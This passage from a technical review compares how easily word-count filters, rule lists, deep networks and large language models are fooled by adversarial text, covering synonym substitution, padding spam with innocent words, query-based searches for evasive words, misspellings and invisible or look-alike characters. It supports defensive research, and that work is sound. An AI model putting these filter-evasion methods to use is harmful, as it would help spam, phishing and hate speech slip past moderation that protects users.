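where b is the bias and w(x) is the weight of word x. Suppose that the attacker may replace up to k words, each with a word from a fixed list of permitted synonyms. For position i, let dᵢ be the largest drop in score that any permitted synonym gives:

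dᵢ = w(xᵢ) − the lowest weight among the synonyms of xᵢ,

or zero if every synonym would raise the score. The lowest score that the attacker can reach is then

s − (the sum of the k largest values of dᵢ).

This holds because a replacement at one position changes only one term of the sum, so the total drop is the sum of the separate drops. A replacement at position i contributes at most dᵢ, so no choice of k positions can produce a larger total drop than the k positions with the largest drops.

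Here are some possible synonyms for the example message:

| Word | Weight | Lowest-scoring synonym | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 2.0 | award (0.4) | 1.6 |
| free | 1.5 | complimentary (0.4) | 1.1 |
| claim | 1.0 | collect (0.3) | 0.7 |
| today | 0.0 | tonight (−0.2) | 0.2 |

Replacing one word with a permitted synonym can lower the score only to 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, so the filter will flag every such version. Replacing two words can lower it to 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2, so "Claim your complimentary award today" passes.

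This takes very little computation. For a film review with 45 replaceable words and four synonyms for each, the formula needs only the weights of the 180 synonyms and of the 45 words they would replace. It can include added words just as easily. If the model counts repetitions, the worst addition is the word with the most negative weight, repeated as many times as the limit allows.

Match rules have an exact worst case too. If a rule requires at least two listed words and a message contains four, the attacker has to replace three of them with unlisted words to evade it.

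The formula works only if each word contributes separately. It needs adjusting for a model that records only whether a word appears, because replacing one of two "prize"s then changes nothing. It also fails if the model scales its word counts by message length, uses pairs of words as input, or faces an attack that limits the similarity of the whole sentence, as TextFooler does. Choosing which changes to make is also harder when they carry different penalties for the attacker. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) showed that finding the successful set of changes with the lowest total penalty is then as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves packing the best selection of items within a weight limit. They solved it to any desired precision by rounding the scores to whole steps.

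No comparable shortcut exists for deep models in general, because the effect of one replacement depends on the others. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) describes a procedure that is guaranteed to find the best attack but has to consider all combinations of substitutions. A faster version keeps only the most promising texts at each step and loses the guarantee. A tester can therefore report the true worst-case accuracy of a word-count model, but usually only an upper limit on that of a deep model. Comparing the two figures directly favours the deep model.

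### Adding innocent words to spam

Researchers attacked word-count spam filters years before TextFooler appeared. Three studies from 2004 and 2005 tested what happens when a spammer adds innocent words, under very different assumptions about what the spammer knows.

Dalvi and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of a naive Bayes filter. Their main collection contained 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack, all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the attacker could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a dictionary. Replacement did less damage, probably because many words have few synonyms, whereas an added word can be anything in the vocabulary. The mailing list may have made the attack unusually easy, since linguistics terms strongly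 indicate legitimate mail there and would rarely appear in spam.

The researchers then built a filter to counter this attack. For each message that looks legitimate, it identifies the spam messages the attacker could have turned into it and counts their probability toward classifying the message as spam. Against added words, the new filter missed only 93 spam messages, one fewer than the original had missed with no attack. Against synonyms, it missed 164. However, the attacker in this test still assumed it faced the old filter.

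At the other extreme, a spammer knows nothing about the filter and just adds plausible words. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu started with one short advert for spyware removal and made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words they tried. They drew the words at random from either a dictionary or a list of common English words. They tested the messages on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on mail from collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

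SpamBayes can label a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. With 50 common words added to a spam advert, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 copies unsure. With 100, it labelled 943 legitimate, and with 200 it labelled all of them legitimate. Dictionary words worked less well, and 400 of them got only 858 copies through. After Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on the original advert, it still labelled 735 of the copies with 100 common words legitimate.

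CRM114 caught every copy in every test. Adding common words pushed its typical score further towards spam, perhaps because it had learned to recognise suspicious word sequences as well as single words. The experiment used only one advert, so it can't show how well either filter would handle spam in general, but it shows that two statistical filters can react to the same attack in opposite ways.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used a much larger dataset of 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They trained two linear filters on it, naive Bayes and a form of logistic regression called maximum entropy. They set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects mistakes in the users' labels. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

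Lowd and Meek measured an attack's strength by how many words it had to add to get half of the blocked spam through the filter. The passive attacks sent the filter no queries. The best one ranked words by how much more common they are in ordinary English than in spam, and added the top ones. The active attacks used the filter's yes-or-no answers. They turned a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the filter flagged it, so that the message was just over the boundary. They then added each dictionary word to that message in turn and recorded which ones got it through. A slower version also found which of those words had the strongest effect.

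| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Queries | Logistic regression: words needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, strongest words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Logistic regression was harder to fool than naive Bayes when the spammer couldn't query the filter, but much easier when they could. Training had given some words large negative weights, up to almost five times the largest in naive Bayes. A spammer is unlikely to guess those words but can find them by testing messages on the filter. So even among linear models, higher clean accuracy didn't mean greater robustness. Restricting the weights during training meant attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but logistic regression was still easier to fool. Finding the words takes many queries for a single message, but a spammer can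 reuse the list on millions of emails.

The same researchers showed in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a linear classifier to attack it. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection if the spammer can send test messages.

Paul Graham, whose techniques SpamBayes used, had argued that padding spam with innocent words would not work. According to Bhowmick and Hazarika, he reasoned that a spammer needs many innocent words to outweigh a single word like "viagra", and that the most effective innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends, differ for every recipient. This argument is reasonable for personal filters, but Lowd and Meek attacked a filter that all users shared, where one list of words works for everybody.

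The early studies also had different results for random dictionary words. In Wittel and Wu's test, adding these words helped spam get past SpamBayes, but it made messages look more like spam to the Hotmail filters. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that so much spam already contained random words that the filters had learned to associate them with spam.

Retraining can use the same effect against a spammer's word list. When Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words per message from the list of strongest words, blocked spam fell by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for logistic regression. After retraining on messages padded from that list, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. They did not then search for a new list. In a simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker did respond, and the filter and attacker kept changing without settling. Words that the attacker used became signs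 of spam, the attacker dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

Retraining a filter on padded spam can also make it misclassify legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which such retraining made a filter more likely to label any message as spam, which increased false alarms. One proposed remedy was to ignore common words.

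### Rules and deep models under the same attack

The early studies attacked only statistical filters, so they can't show whether a deep model is harder to fool than a list of rules. Rusert and colleagues tested this most directly, using offensive tweets. They compared a word list, which flags a tweet if it contains any listed word, with four deep systems: two based on BERT, MIDAS (the group of three networks that failed without spaces), and Google's Perspective, a convolutional network in commercial use.

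The main attack replaces the words that most affect a deep model's output with words that have similar vectors. The researchers searched for changes that fooled one deep system, then tried the altered tweets on the others and on the word list. The table gives the share of offensive tweets caught before and after the changes, averaged over attacks guided by different systems.

| Classifier | First collection | Detections lost | Second collection | Detections lost |
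|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 54% → 38% | 30% | 82% → 41% | 50% |
| First BERT system | 61% → 35% | 43% | 96% → 52% | 46% |
| Second BERT system | 69% → 32% | 54% | 93% → 39% | 58% |
| MIDAS | 66% → 37% | 44% | 99% → 56% | 43% |
| Perspective | 68% → 41% | 40% | 97% → 54% | 44% |

On the first collection, the word list lost the smallest share of its detections and finished ahead of both BERT systems. On the second, only one BERT system did worse than the list. The result also depends on the word vectors used in the attack. For the attack in the table, the researchers had adjusted the vectors on deleted tweets. With standard vectors, the list lost 39% of its detections on the first collection, while the first BERT system lost 36%.

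The list had an advantage throughout because no attack searched for its weaknesses. Rusert and colleagues did not use it to guide an attack because it returns only yes or no. Deep systems fell to nearly zero when they were used to guide attacks on themselves, and the list might well do the same against someone looking for gaps in it. An attack like TextFooler would need changes to find those gaps. If a tweet contains two listed words, deleting either one leaves the answer the same. The attack would then rate every word as unimportant, and the list would look robust only because the attack had nothing to guide it.

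The changes also altered the meaning of some tweets; readers judged that 31 of 50 kept their full meaning. When an insult had been changed to a harmless word, a keyword list that stopped flagging the tweet was not necessarily wrong.

The experiment confirms that adding words does not affect keyword rules. Adding "love" to every tweet left the word list's accuracy unchanged, while the deep systems lost 0 to 14 points.

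For email, the closest comparison comes from Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails in a calmer, more professional style, and gave the originals and the rewritten versions to eleven detectors. One was SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that combines hand-written rules with statistical methods. The others included two commercial filters, three word-count models and five large language models. These are the results for 400 phishing and 400 legitimate emails, with the rewriting guided by a few examples:

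| Detector | Phishing caught, original | Phishing caught, rewritten | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | 399 | 376 | 32 |
| Llama 3 | 396 | 367 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 399 | 365 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 390 | 363 | 6 |
| Gmail | 396 | 349 | 13 |
| SpamAssassin | 396 | 340 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 384 | 337 | 21 |
| Naive Bayes | 388 | 336 | 25 |
| Logistic regression | 393 | 327 | 19 |
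| Support vector machine | 390 | 318 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 386 | 311 | 18 |

(The paper's own recall percentages differ, because its tables swap the labels of the two classes. The counts that it lists as correctly detected phishing don't change when the phishing emails do, so they must refer to the legitimate emails.)

Three language models caught more of the rewritten phishing than SpamAssassin and flagged fewer legitimate emails, but two others caught less. SpamAssassin did slightly better than the word-count models on this collection, and on a second one it caught 465 of 600 rewritten phishing emails, compared with 418 to 460 for those models. But SpamAssassin also has a statistical component, so it is an imperfect test of rules alone. The emails were also rewritten in a fixed way, without searching for changes that would fool any particular detector. The language models date from 2024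 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites this experiment as evidence that traditional filters fail and that robust detection will increasingly rely on systems such as BERT and GPT-4o. The figures support only part of that, because Afane and colleagues did not test BERT, and Proofpoint, which they class as traditional, caught the most rewritten phishing, though it also flagged the most legitimate mail.

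More recent robustness tests mostly leave out rules. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* compares six deep models. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), which tests moderation of Chinese text with disguised characters, covers twelve large language models but no word list. Salman and colleagues tested filtering apps in 2026 with the default machine-learning settings and no keywords, and their 2022 study of 31 SMS models also had no keyword filter. The claim that deep models are harder to fool than rules is therefore largely untested, though it is what an operator with an old keyword list would most want to know.

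## Does depth matter, or how the text is split into pieces?

Most of the shallow models in these tests took whole words as input, while BERT and similar models took parts of words. Some of the difference between them may come from the input units rather than the number of layers. A shallow model can also work on letters, and a deep one on whole words, so the two explanations can be tested separately.

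### One misspelling, three kinds of input

Suppose a spammer swaps two letters in the first word of "Congratulations, you have won a free prize" and writes "Congratluations".

If "congratulations" is altered into a string that wasn't in the training data, a word-count model ignores the new string, and a word-level network treats it as "unknown". What the network learned about "congratulations" then doesn't reach its later layers, however many there are.

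A sub-word tokenizer might split the string into "con", "gr", "at", "lu" and "ations". Each piece has a vector, but the model learned it mostly from other words. Changing one letter can alter the whole split. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that replacing random characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting words at the same rate.

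A model that uses character n-grams counts short runs of letters. "Congratulations" contains 65 runs of one to five letters, and the swap destroys 18 of them. The other 47 remain, including "congr" and "ation", so a linear model still has most of the evidence. Short words lose a larger share of their runs. "Prize" has 15, and "pr1ze" keeps only six of them.

### Seven hate-speech detectors

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven published hate-speech detectors. Two, a logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network), took runs of one to five characters as input. The other five worked on words. They were a logistic regression, an LSTM, and three copies of a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, each trained on different data.

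The researchers altered the hateful posts in six ways, without consulting the models:

- They swapped two inner letters in each longer word.
- They replaced letters with similar-looking digits.
- They put a space inside each content word.
- They removed all the spaces.
- They added 10 to 50 common English words.
- They added 10 to 50 words that were common in the non-hateful training posts.

They report F1 scores for the hateful class. If p is the share of flagged posts that are hateful and r is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, then

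F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model caught no hateful posts. In the table, "mixed network" is the convolutional and recurrent one, and A, B and C are three collections of tweets.

| Model and data | Original | Typos | Digits | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
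| Character perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Word mixed network, A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Word mixed network, B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Word mixed network, C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Word LSTM, B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Word logistic regression, A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

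Removing the spaces turned each post into a single unknown word, and all five word models, shallow and deep, stopped working. The two character models had the same input and data, and their scores never differed by more than 0.05, so the perceptron's extra layer made little difference. Splitting the text into characters did not protect either model against added words.

The last attack removed all the spaces and added the single word "love":

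| Model and data | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Character perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Word mixed network, A | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Word mixed network, B | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Word mixed network, C | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Word LSTM, B | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Word logistic regression, A | 0.50 | 0.00 |

(The paper labels these scores as averages over the classes. An average of 0.00 would mean that the models also misjudged every ordinary post, so they are probably scores for the hateful class. Some starting scores also differ from those in the first table.)

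A shallow character model thus resisted the attack better than a deep word model. The same attack worked on Google's Perspective, lowering its toxicity scores for nine insulting sentences from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37.

The size of the gap is less certain because the character and word models classified different data. The character models classified Wikipedia comments averaging 84 words, while the word models classified tweets of about 20 words. Adding 10 to 50 words dilutes a tweet much more than a comment. The data made a large difference even for a single design, as adding common words lowered the mixed network's score to 0.64 on one collection of tweets and 0.18 on another.

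The result for removed spaces is more certain, because any classifier with a word vocabulary would treat a post without spaces as one unknown word. But a program that puts the spaces back would undo the damage, as it did for the word list that Rusert and colleagues tested.

Using characters did not reduce accuracy much on unaltered text. When Gröndahl and colleagues trained several models on collection B, the character logistic regression had an average F1 of 0.82 over the two classes, compared with 0.78 for the LSTM and 0.83 for the mixed network.

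### When the attacker chooses the misspelling

Those typos were random, but Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, searched for the most damaging ones. Their program could swap, drop or insert letters inside a word, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. It tried every permitted edit until one changed the model's answer. To add a second edit, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched again. The models classified short reviews of films, and three of them were LSTMs that differed mainly in their input.

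| Model and input | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits | Success rate, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 49% |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 56% |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 80% |
| BERT, parts of words | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 73% |

Here the word model was the hardest to fool. A word model maps almost every misspelling of "beautiful" to the same unknown word, so the attacker has few different inputs to try. A character model receives a different input for each misspelling. There are about 200 ways to insert one letter inside "beautiful", and the attacker needs only one that works. This fits HotFlip, which fooled a character-level network by changing about 4% of the characters.

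Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity. For a given sentence, it is

sensitivity = number of different inputs that reach the classifier / number of misspellings tried,

averaged over sentences. If 200 misspellings all become "unknown", the sensitivity is 0.5%. If the classifier receives each as a different input, it is 100%. Low sensitivity is no guarantee of robustness, because the classifier may depend on the word that has gone missing, but it limits what a search can achieve.

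Their defence puts a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the representation. It then predicts the intended word from this and the rest of the sentence. When the recogniser can't identify a word, one version substitutes a neutral word such as "a", and another uses a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary. The second version got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the first. But the neutral word protected BERT slightly better, apparently because it left the attacker fewer different inputs to try.

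With the neutral-word version of the defence in place, BERT classified 75.0% of reviews correctly after one edit and the word LSTM 63.2%. The defence also reversed which classifier was easier to fool, measured by the share of its correct answers that one edit overturned. That share fell from 49% to 15% for BERT and from 26% to 21% for the LSTM. The defence changed only the form in which a misspelt word reached each classifier, not the number of layers.

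### Invisible and look-alike characters

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) searched for where to place invisible and look-alike characters to harm a model's performance most. An invisible character between two words can become an extra unknown token. Inside a word, it can also split the word into shorter pieces. A Cyrillic look-alike turns a familiar word into a rare or unknown one.

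The effect of invisible characters depended on the model's tokenizer. They lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa model on sentence pairs but had no effect on IBM's toxic-comment classifier or on a DistilBERT model that classified emotions. Boucher and colleagues think that the tokenizers of those two models probably discard these characters. Look-alike characters and two other tricks, which use control characters to reorder or delete text, still cut the performance of IBM's classifier by up to 75%.

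The 2026 SMS tests by Salman and colleagues show a similar contrast between two publicly available spam models. One based on RoBERTa caught 99.7% of the original spam but 17.6% after they inserted invisible characters. One based on the smaller DistilBERT fell from 97.7% to 91.3%. A difference in tokenizers would explain this better than a difference in depth, but two public BERT models lost about 20 points each, so discarding the invisible characters may not fully explain the difference.

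The researchers also trained models of their own. These are the shares of spam that some of them caught:

| Model | Original | Letters swapped | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | 76.8% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 73.5% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Convolutional network | 85.5% | 42.6% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
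| BERT | 99.0% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 41.3% |

The last two columns are identical for the first three models, as expected if both attacks turned the same words into unknowns. Only BERT's results differ much between the two columns, and on look-alikes it caught far less spam than the LSTM, perhaps because the LSTM had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam. Depth does not explain the order on swapped letters either, because fastText, a shallow model that averages learned vectors, did much better than the convolutional network.

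The models fail on different messages, so combining them can catch more spam. Salman and colleagues caught 83.4% of the spam with look-alikes by flagging any message that at least one of fastText, the LSTM and BERT flagged. But the combination would also flag more legitimate messages, between 2.9% and 3.5% judging by each model's own false-alarm rate, compared with 0.3% for BERT alone.

Boucher and colleagues suggest converting the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software, so that the classifier gets what a person would see. In a test on machine translation, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters and most that used look-alike characters, but it lowered the translation quality score on unaltered text by 6.2%.

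### Which models make the same mistakes

If two models share a weakness, texts altered to fool one should often fool the other. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, used this to compare the influence of depth and input units across 63 neural models. The models included LSTMs and convolutional networks of one to six layers, with words, characters or both as input, along with BERT and two of its relatives.

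For a baseline, the researchers trained two copies of a model from different random starting values and measured how often texts that fooled one copy also fooled the other. They then made altered texts with a model that differed in one respect and measured how much the rate differed from the baseline. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

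| What differed between the models | News by topic | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Input units | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Type of network | 19.7 | 14.5 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Changing the input units had four to six times as much effect as changing the number of layers. Input units also had the larger effect under the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but the differences were much smaller, at 3.0 points for input units and 1.3 for layers on the news items.

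This is good evidence that models with the same input units tend to make the same mistakes. It is weaker evidence about which models are harder to fool, since two models can have different weaknesses and be equally easy to attack directly. The study also included no linear models and covered only a narrow range of depths.

Some kinds of model resisted transferred texts better than others. On the news items, these texts fooled word models with randomly initialised vectors 41.5% of the time on average, character models 26.3% and the BERT family 21.0%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that character models are more robust to transfer than word or sub-word models, but the BERT family did better by these figures. Its members combine sub-word input with pretraining and more layers, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three helped.

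### Matched models since 2025

More recent work comes closer to isolating the tokenizer's effect. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models with the same architecture and about one billion parameters each, but gave each a different existing tokenizer. They drew the training text from the same sources and gave any token that appeared in several models the same starting vector in each. They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, with changes such as typing errors and look-alike letters.

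Of the fourteen models Altıntaş and colleagues compared, two were substantially more robust than those with standard sub-word tokenizers. One used ByT5's tokenizer, which treats each byte of the stored text as a token, and the other used TokenMonster, which looks ahead in the text before choosing a split. Because all fourteen were trained on the same number of tokens, the byte-level model achieved this with about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues report that the pattern held across model sizes. Every model performed poorly on unusual Unicode formatting, such as letters inside circles.

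*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a model that takes in bytes and assembles them into words. It lost less accuracy than a model with an ordinary tokenizer when the researchers shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the letters in each word. When they put the questions in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the byte-based one.

Token vectors matter as well as how the text is split. In *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), two models used the same tokenizer, so both split a misspelt word into the same pieces. One model built each token's vector from the token's bytes, which gives similar spellings similar vectors. Its predictions changed less than the other model's across 110 pairs of clean and misspelt prompts, though the comparison rests on a single training run.

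Tao and colleagues compared nine models that turn sentences into vectors and range from 23 million to 335 million parameters. Their fitted curves imply that deleting a tenth of the words would leave every model with 85% to 87% of its original score on a similarity task, so size made little difference. Replacing a tenth of the characters would leave between 42% and 57%. Tokenizers helped to explain this wider range, since models with the same tokenizer had closer results. These findings apply only to models with similar training, and results varied much more among models without it.

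All of these experiments used fixed or random changes. The search by Pruthi and colleagues gives reason to doubt that byte-level models would keep their lead against an attacker who picks the most damaging misspelling, because these models also receive every misspelling as a different input.

### How much letter swaps prove

The SMS tests give some support to deep models. RoBERTa in 2022 and BERT in 2026 did well on swapped letters even though the swaps break up their tokens. A pretrained model can evidently make up for many bad splits, so the tokenizer does not decide everything.

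BERT copes much less well when the attacker chooses the swap. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, one chosen swap lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, about the same as the word LSTM's 64.3%. After two swaps, BERT's accuracy fell to 47.4%, below the LSTM's 53.6%.

Xie, Brophy and colleagues ran twelve attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained transformer, in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. DeepWordBug's misspellings succeeded 74% to 99% of the time across six collections of reviews, tweets and comments. Together, the twelve attacks fooled BERT and RoBERTa equally often, about 60% of the time, although RoBERTa had done far better than BERT on randomly swapped letters in the 2022 SMS study.

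### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate the effects of depth and input units, researchers would need to vary both in one experiment. They could train classifiers with zero, two, six and twelve hidden layers on the same labelled texts, with word, sub-word and character versions of each. Comparing models with the same tokenizer would show the effect of depth, and comparing models with the same depth would show the effect of the tokenizer. A second set of the networks, pretrained on the same general text, would show how much of any advantage comes from pretraining.

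A test would have to attack each model with the same fixed alterations and with a separate search for alterations that fool that model, under the same limits on edits and queries. If depth protects a classifier, the attack success rate should fall as layers are added, whichever tokenizer the models use. If the input units matter more, the rate should change little with depth and a lot with the tokenizer. Existing results suggest that the best tokenizer may depend on the attack, with character tokenizers doing better against random typos and word tokenizers doing better against typos chosen to fool the model.

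Parts of this experiment have been done. Gröndahl and colleagues compared two depths on the same character input, TokSuite compares fourteen tokenizers in otherwise matched models, and Yuan and colleagues varied both factors but compared their models by transfer. One difficulty is that, going by the amounts of text in TokSuite, a byte-level model needs nearly five times as many tokens for the same text as one with Gemma 2's tokenizer, so it does far more computation at equal depth. The experiment would therefore also need to compare models that use the same amount of computation.

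## Are larger models harder to fool?

Larger models resist misspellings better than smaller ones, but how well they resist replaced or added words varies from task to task. Larger models usually have more layers and more pretraining, both of which may make a classifier harder to fool. Researchers usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A small LSTM has about a million, BERT about 110 million, and large language models billions.

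### Four models and eight attacks

The BODEGA benchmark of Przybyła and colleagues compares models of different sizes on four tasks related to misinformation:

- In fact checking, the model decides whether a passage of evidence supports a claim or refutes it.
- In rumour detection, it decides whether a Twitter thread starts from a rumour.
- In the news task, it decides whether an article comes from a strongly partisan outlet.
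- In propaganda detection, it decides whether a sentence uses a propaganda technique.

The researchers attacked an LSTM trained from scratch, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a language model Google released in 2024. They used DeepWordBug, TextFooler, the genetic attack, BAE, BERT-Attack, SCPN, PWWS, and SememePSO, another word-replacement attack.

Most tests set a limit on how much an attack may change a text and then count its successes. BODEGA has no such limit, but gives less credit for larger changes. The score for one altered text is

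score = success × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters.

Success is 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A separate model, BLEURT, rates the similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. The similarity of characters is

1 − (number of character edits / length of the longer text),

where the number of edits is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

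In the film review that became "A drab plot and horrific acting spoil this film," changing "dull" to "drab" takes three character edits and changing "terrible" to "horrific" takes five. The review has 48 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 8/48 = 0.83. If BLEURT rated the similarity in meaning at 0.75, the score would be 1 × 0.75 × 0.83 = 0.62. An attack's overall score is its average over all the texts it tried, with each failure counting as zero. A higher score therefore means the model is easier to fool with small changes.

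The table shows the highest score that any of the eight attacks reached against each model. These are targeted attacks, which start from misinformation that the model had correctly identified and try to make the model classify it as credible.

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
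| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The LSTM, by far the smallest model, was the easiest to fool on every task. It used the same tokenizer as BERT, so the gap between them does not come from how they split the text. But BERT is both deeper and pretrained, and the test can't separate the effect of depth from that of pretraining.

Models larger than BERT were clearly harder to fool only on partisan news, where the best attack also needed an average of 2,313 queries per article against Gemma 7B and 754 against BERT. On the other three tasks, both versions of Gemma were easier to fool than BERT. On fact checking, the best attack score against Gemma 7B was 27% higher than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that a smaller model may be the better choice where people try to evade the classifier, but they have no explanation for the result.

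BERT's lead depends partly on which texts the attacker starts from. In a second version of the test, the attacks targeted both credible and non-credible texts, and any change in the classifier's answer counted as a successful attack. Gemma 7B did better than BERT on partisan news (0.45 against 0.60, where lower is better) and propaganda (0.44 against 0.50), about the same on rumours, and worse on fact checking (0.58 against 0.53).

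The models also differ in how they were fine-tuned. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma by training a small set of added parameters and storing the rest at reduced precision, whereas they fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way. Gemma's weaknesses could come from this method. BODEGA includes no shallow model, so it can't show whether any of its four models is harder to fool than naive Bayes.

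### Misspellings and replaced words

The effect of size is much clearer for misspellings than for replaced words. These are the success rates of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and BERT-Attack, which replaces them, in the targeted tests:

| Task and attack | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, DeepWordBug | 64% | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| Fact checking, BERT-Attack | 85% | 62% | 76% | 80% |
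| Rumours, DeepWordBug | 91% | 56% | 35% | 31% |
| Rumours, BERT-Attack | 95% | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Partisan news, DeepWordBug | 47% | 20% | 34% | 5% |
| Partisan news, BERT-Attack | 96% | 95% | 95% | 55% |
| Propaganda, DeepWordBug | 72% | 64% | 38% | 29% |
| Propaganda, BERT-Attack | 94% | 79% | 85% | 78% |

DeepWordBug succeeded less often at each step up in model size, with one exception. This may be because larger models train on far more text, including text with typing errors. BERT-Attack shows no such pattern. It fooled Gemma 7B on essentially every rumour thread, but its score there was only 0.44 because the altered threads averaged 0.46 on BLEURT, which measures similarity of meaning.

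The choice of attack may explain BERT's lead over Gemma on fact checking more simply than size does. BERT-Attack takes its replacement words from BERT, and Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected that such words do less damage to a classifier built from BERT. Attacks that get their words elsewhere fooled BERT more often than Gemma 7B on this task. TextFooler fooled BERT on 49% of the claims and Gemma 7B on 40%, PWWS fooled them on 47% and 37%, and the genetic attack on 63% and 58%. This explanation does not work for rumours, where TextFooler fooled BERT 70% of the time and Gemma 7B 90%.

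Other comparisons also found that size helps against misspellings. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama, Meta's language model, on maths problems with altered wording. Its measure of fragility under spelling changes fell from 10% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 2% for those with 70 and 405 billion. Under changes involving negation, it fell only from 22% for the smallest model to 17% and 18% for the larger two. This evidence is indirect, because maths problems aren't a classification task and *FLUKE* didn't search for the most damaging spellings. For replaced words, *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) is more favourable to larger models than BODEGA is. It found that TextFooler did more damage to smaller models than to larger ones such as RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large.

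A stronger search can erase such differences. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) improved an attack that follows several partly altered texts at once and can delete words as well as replace them. On the BODEGA tasks, it succeeded more than 99% of the time against an LSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model trained on altered text, but they did not test it on Gemma.

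### Ten sizes of the same model

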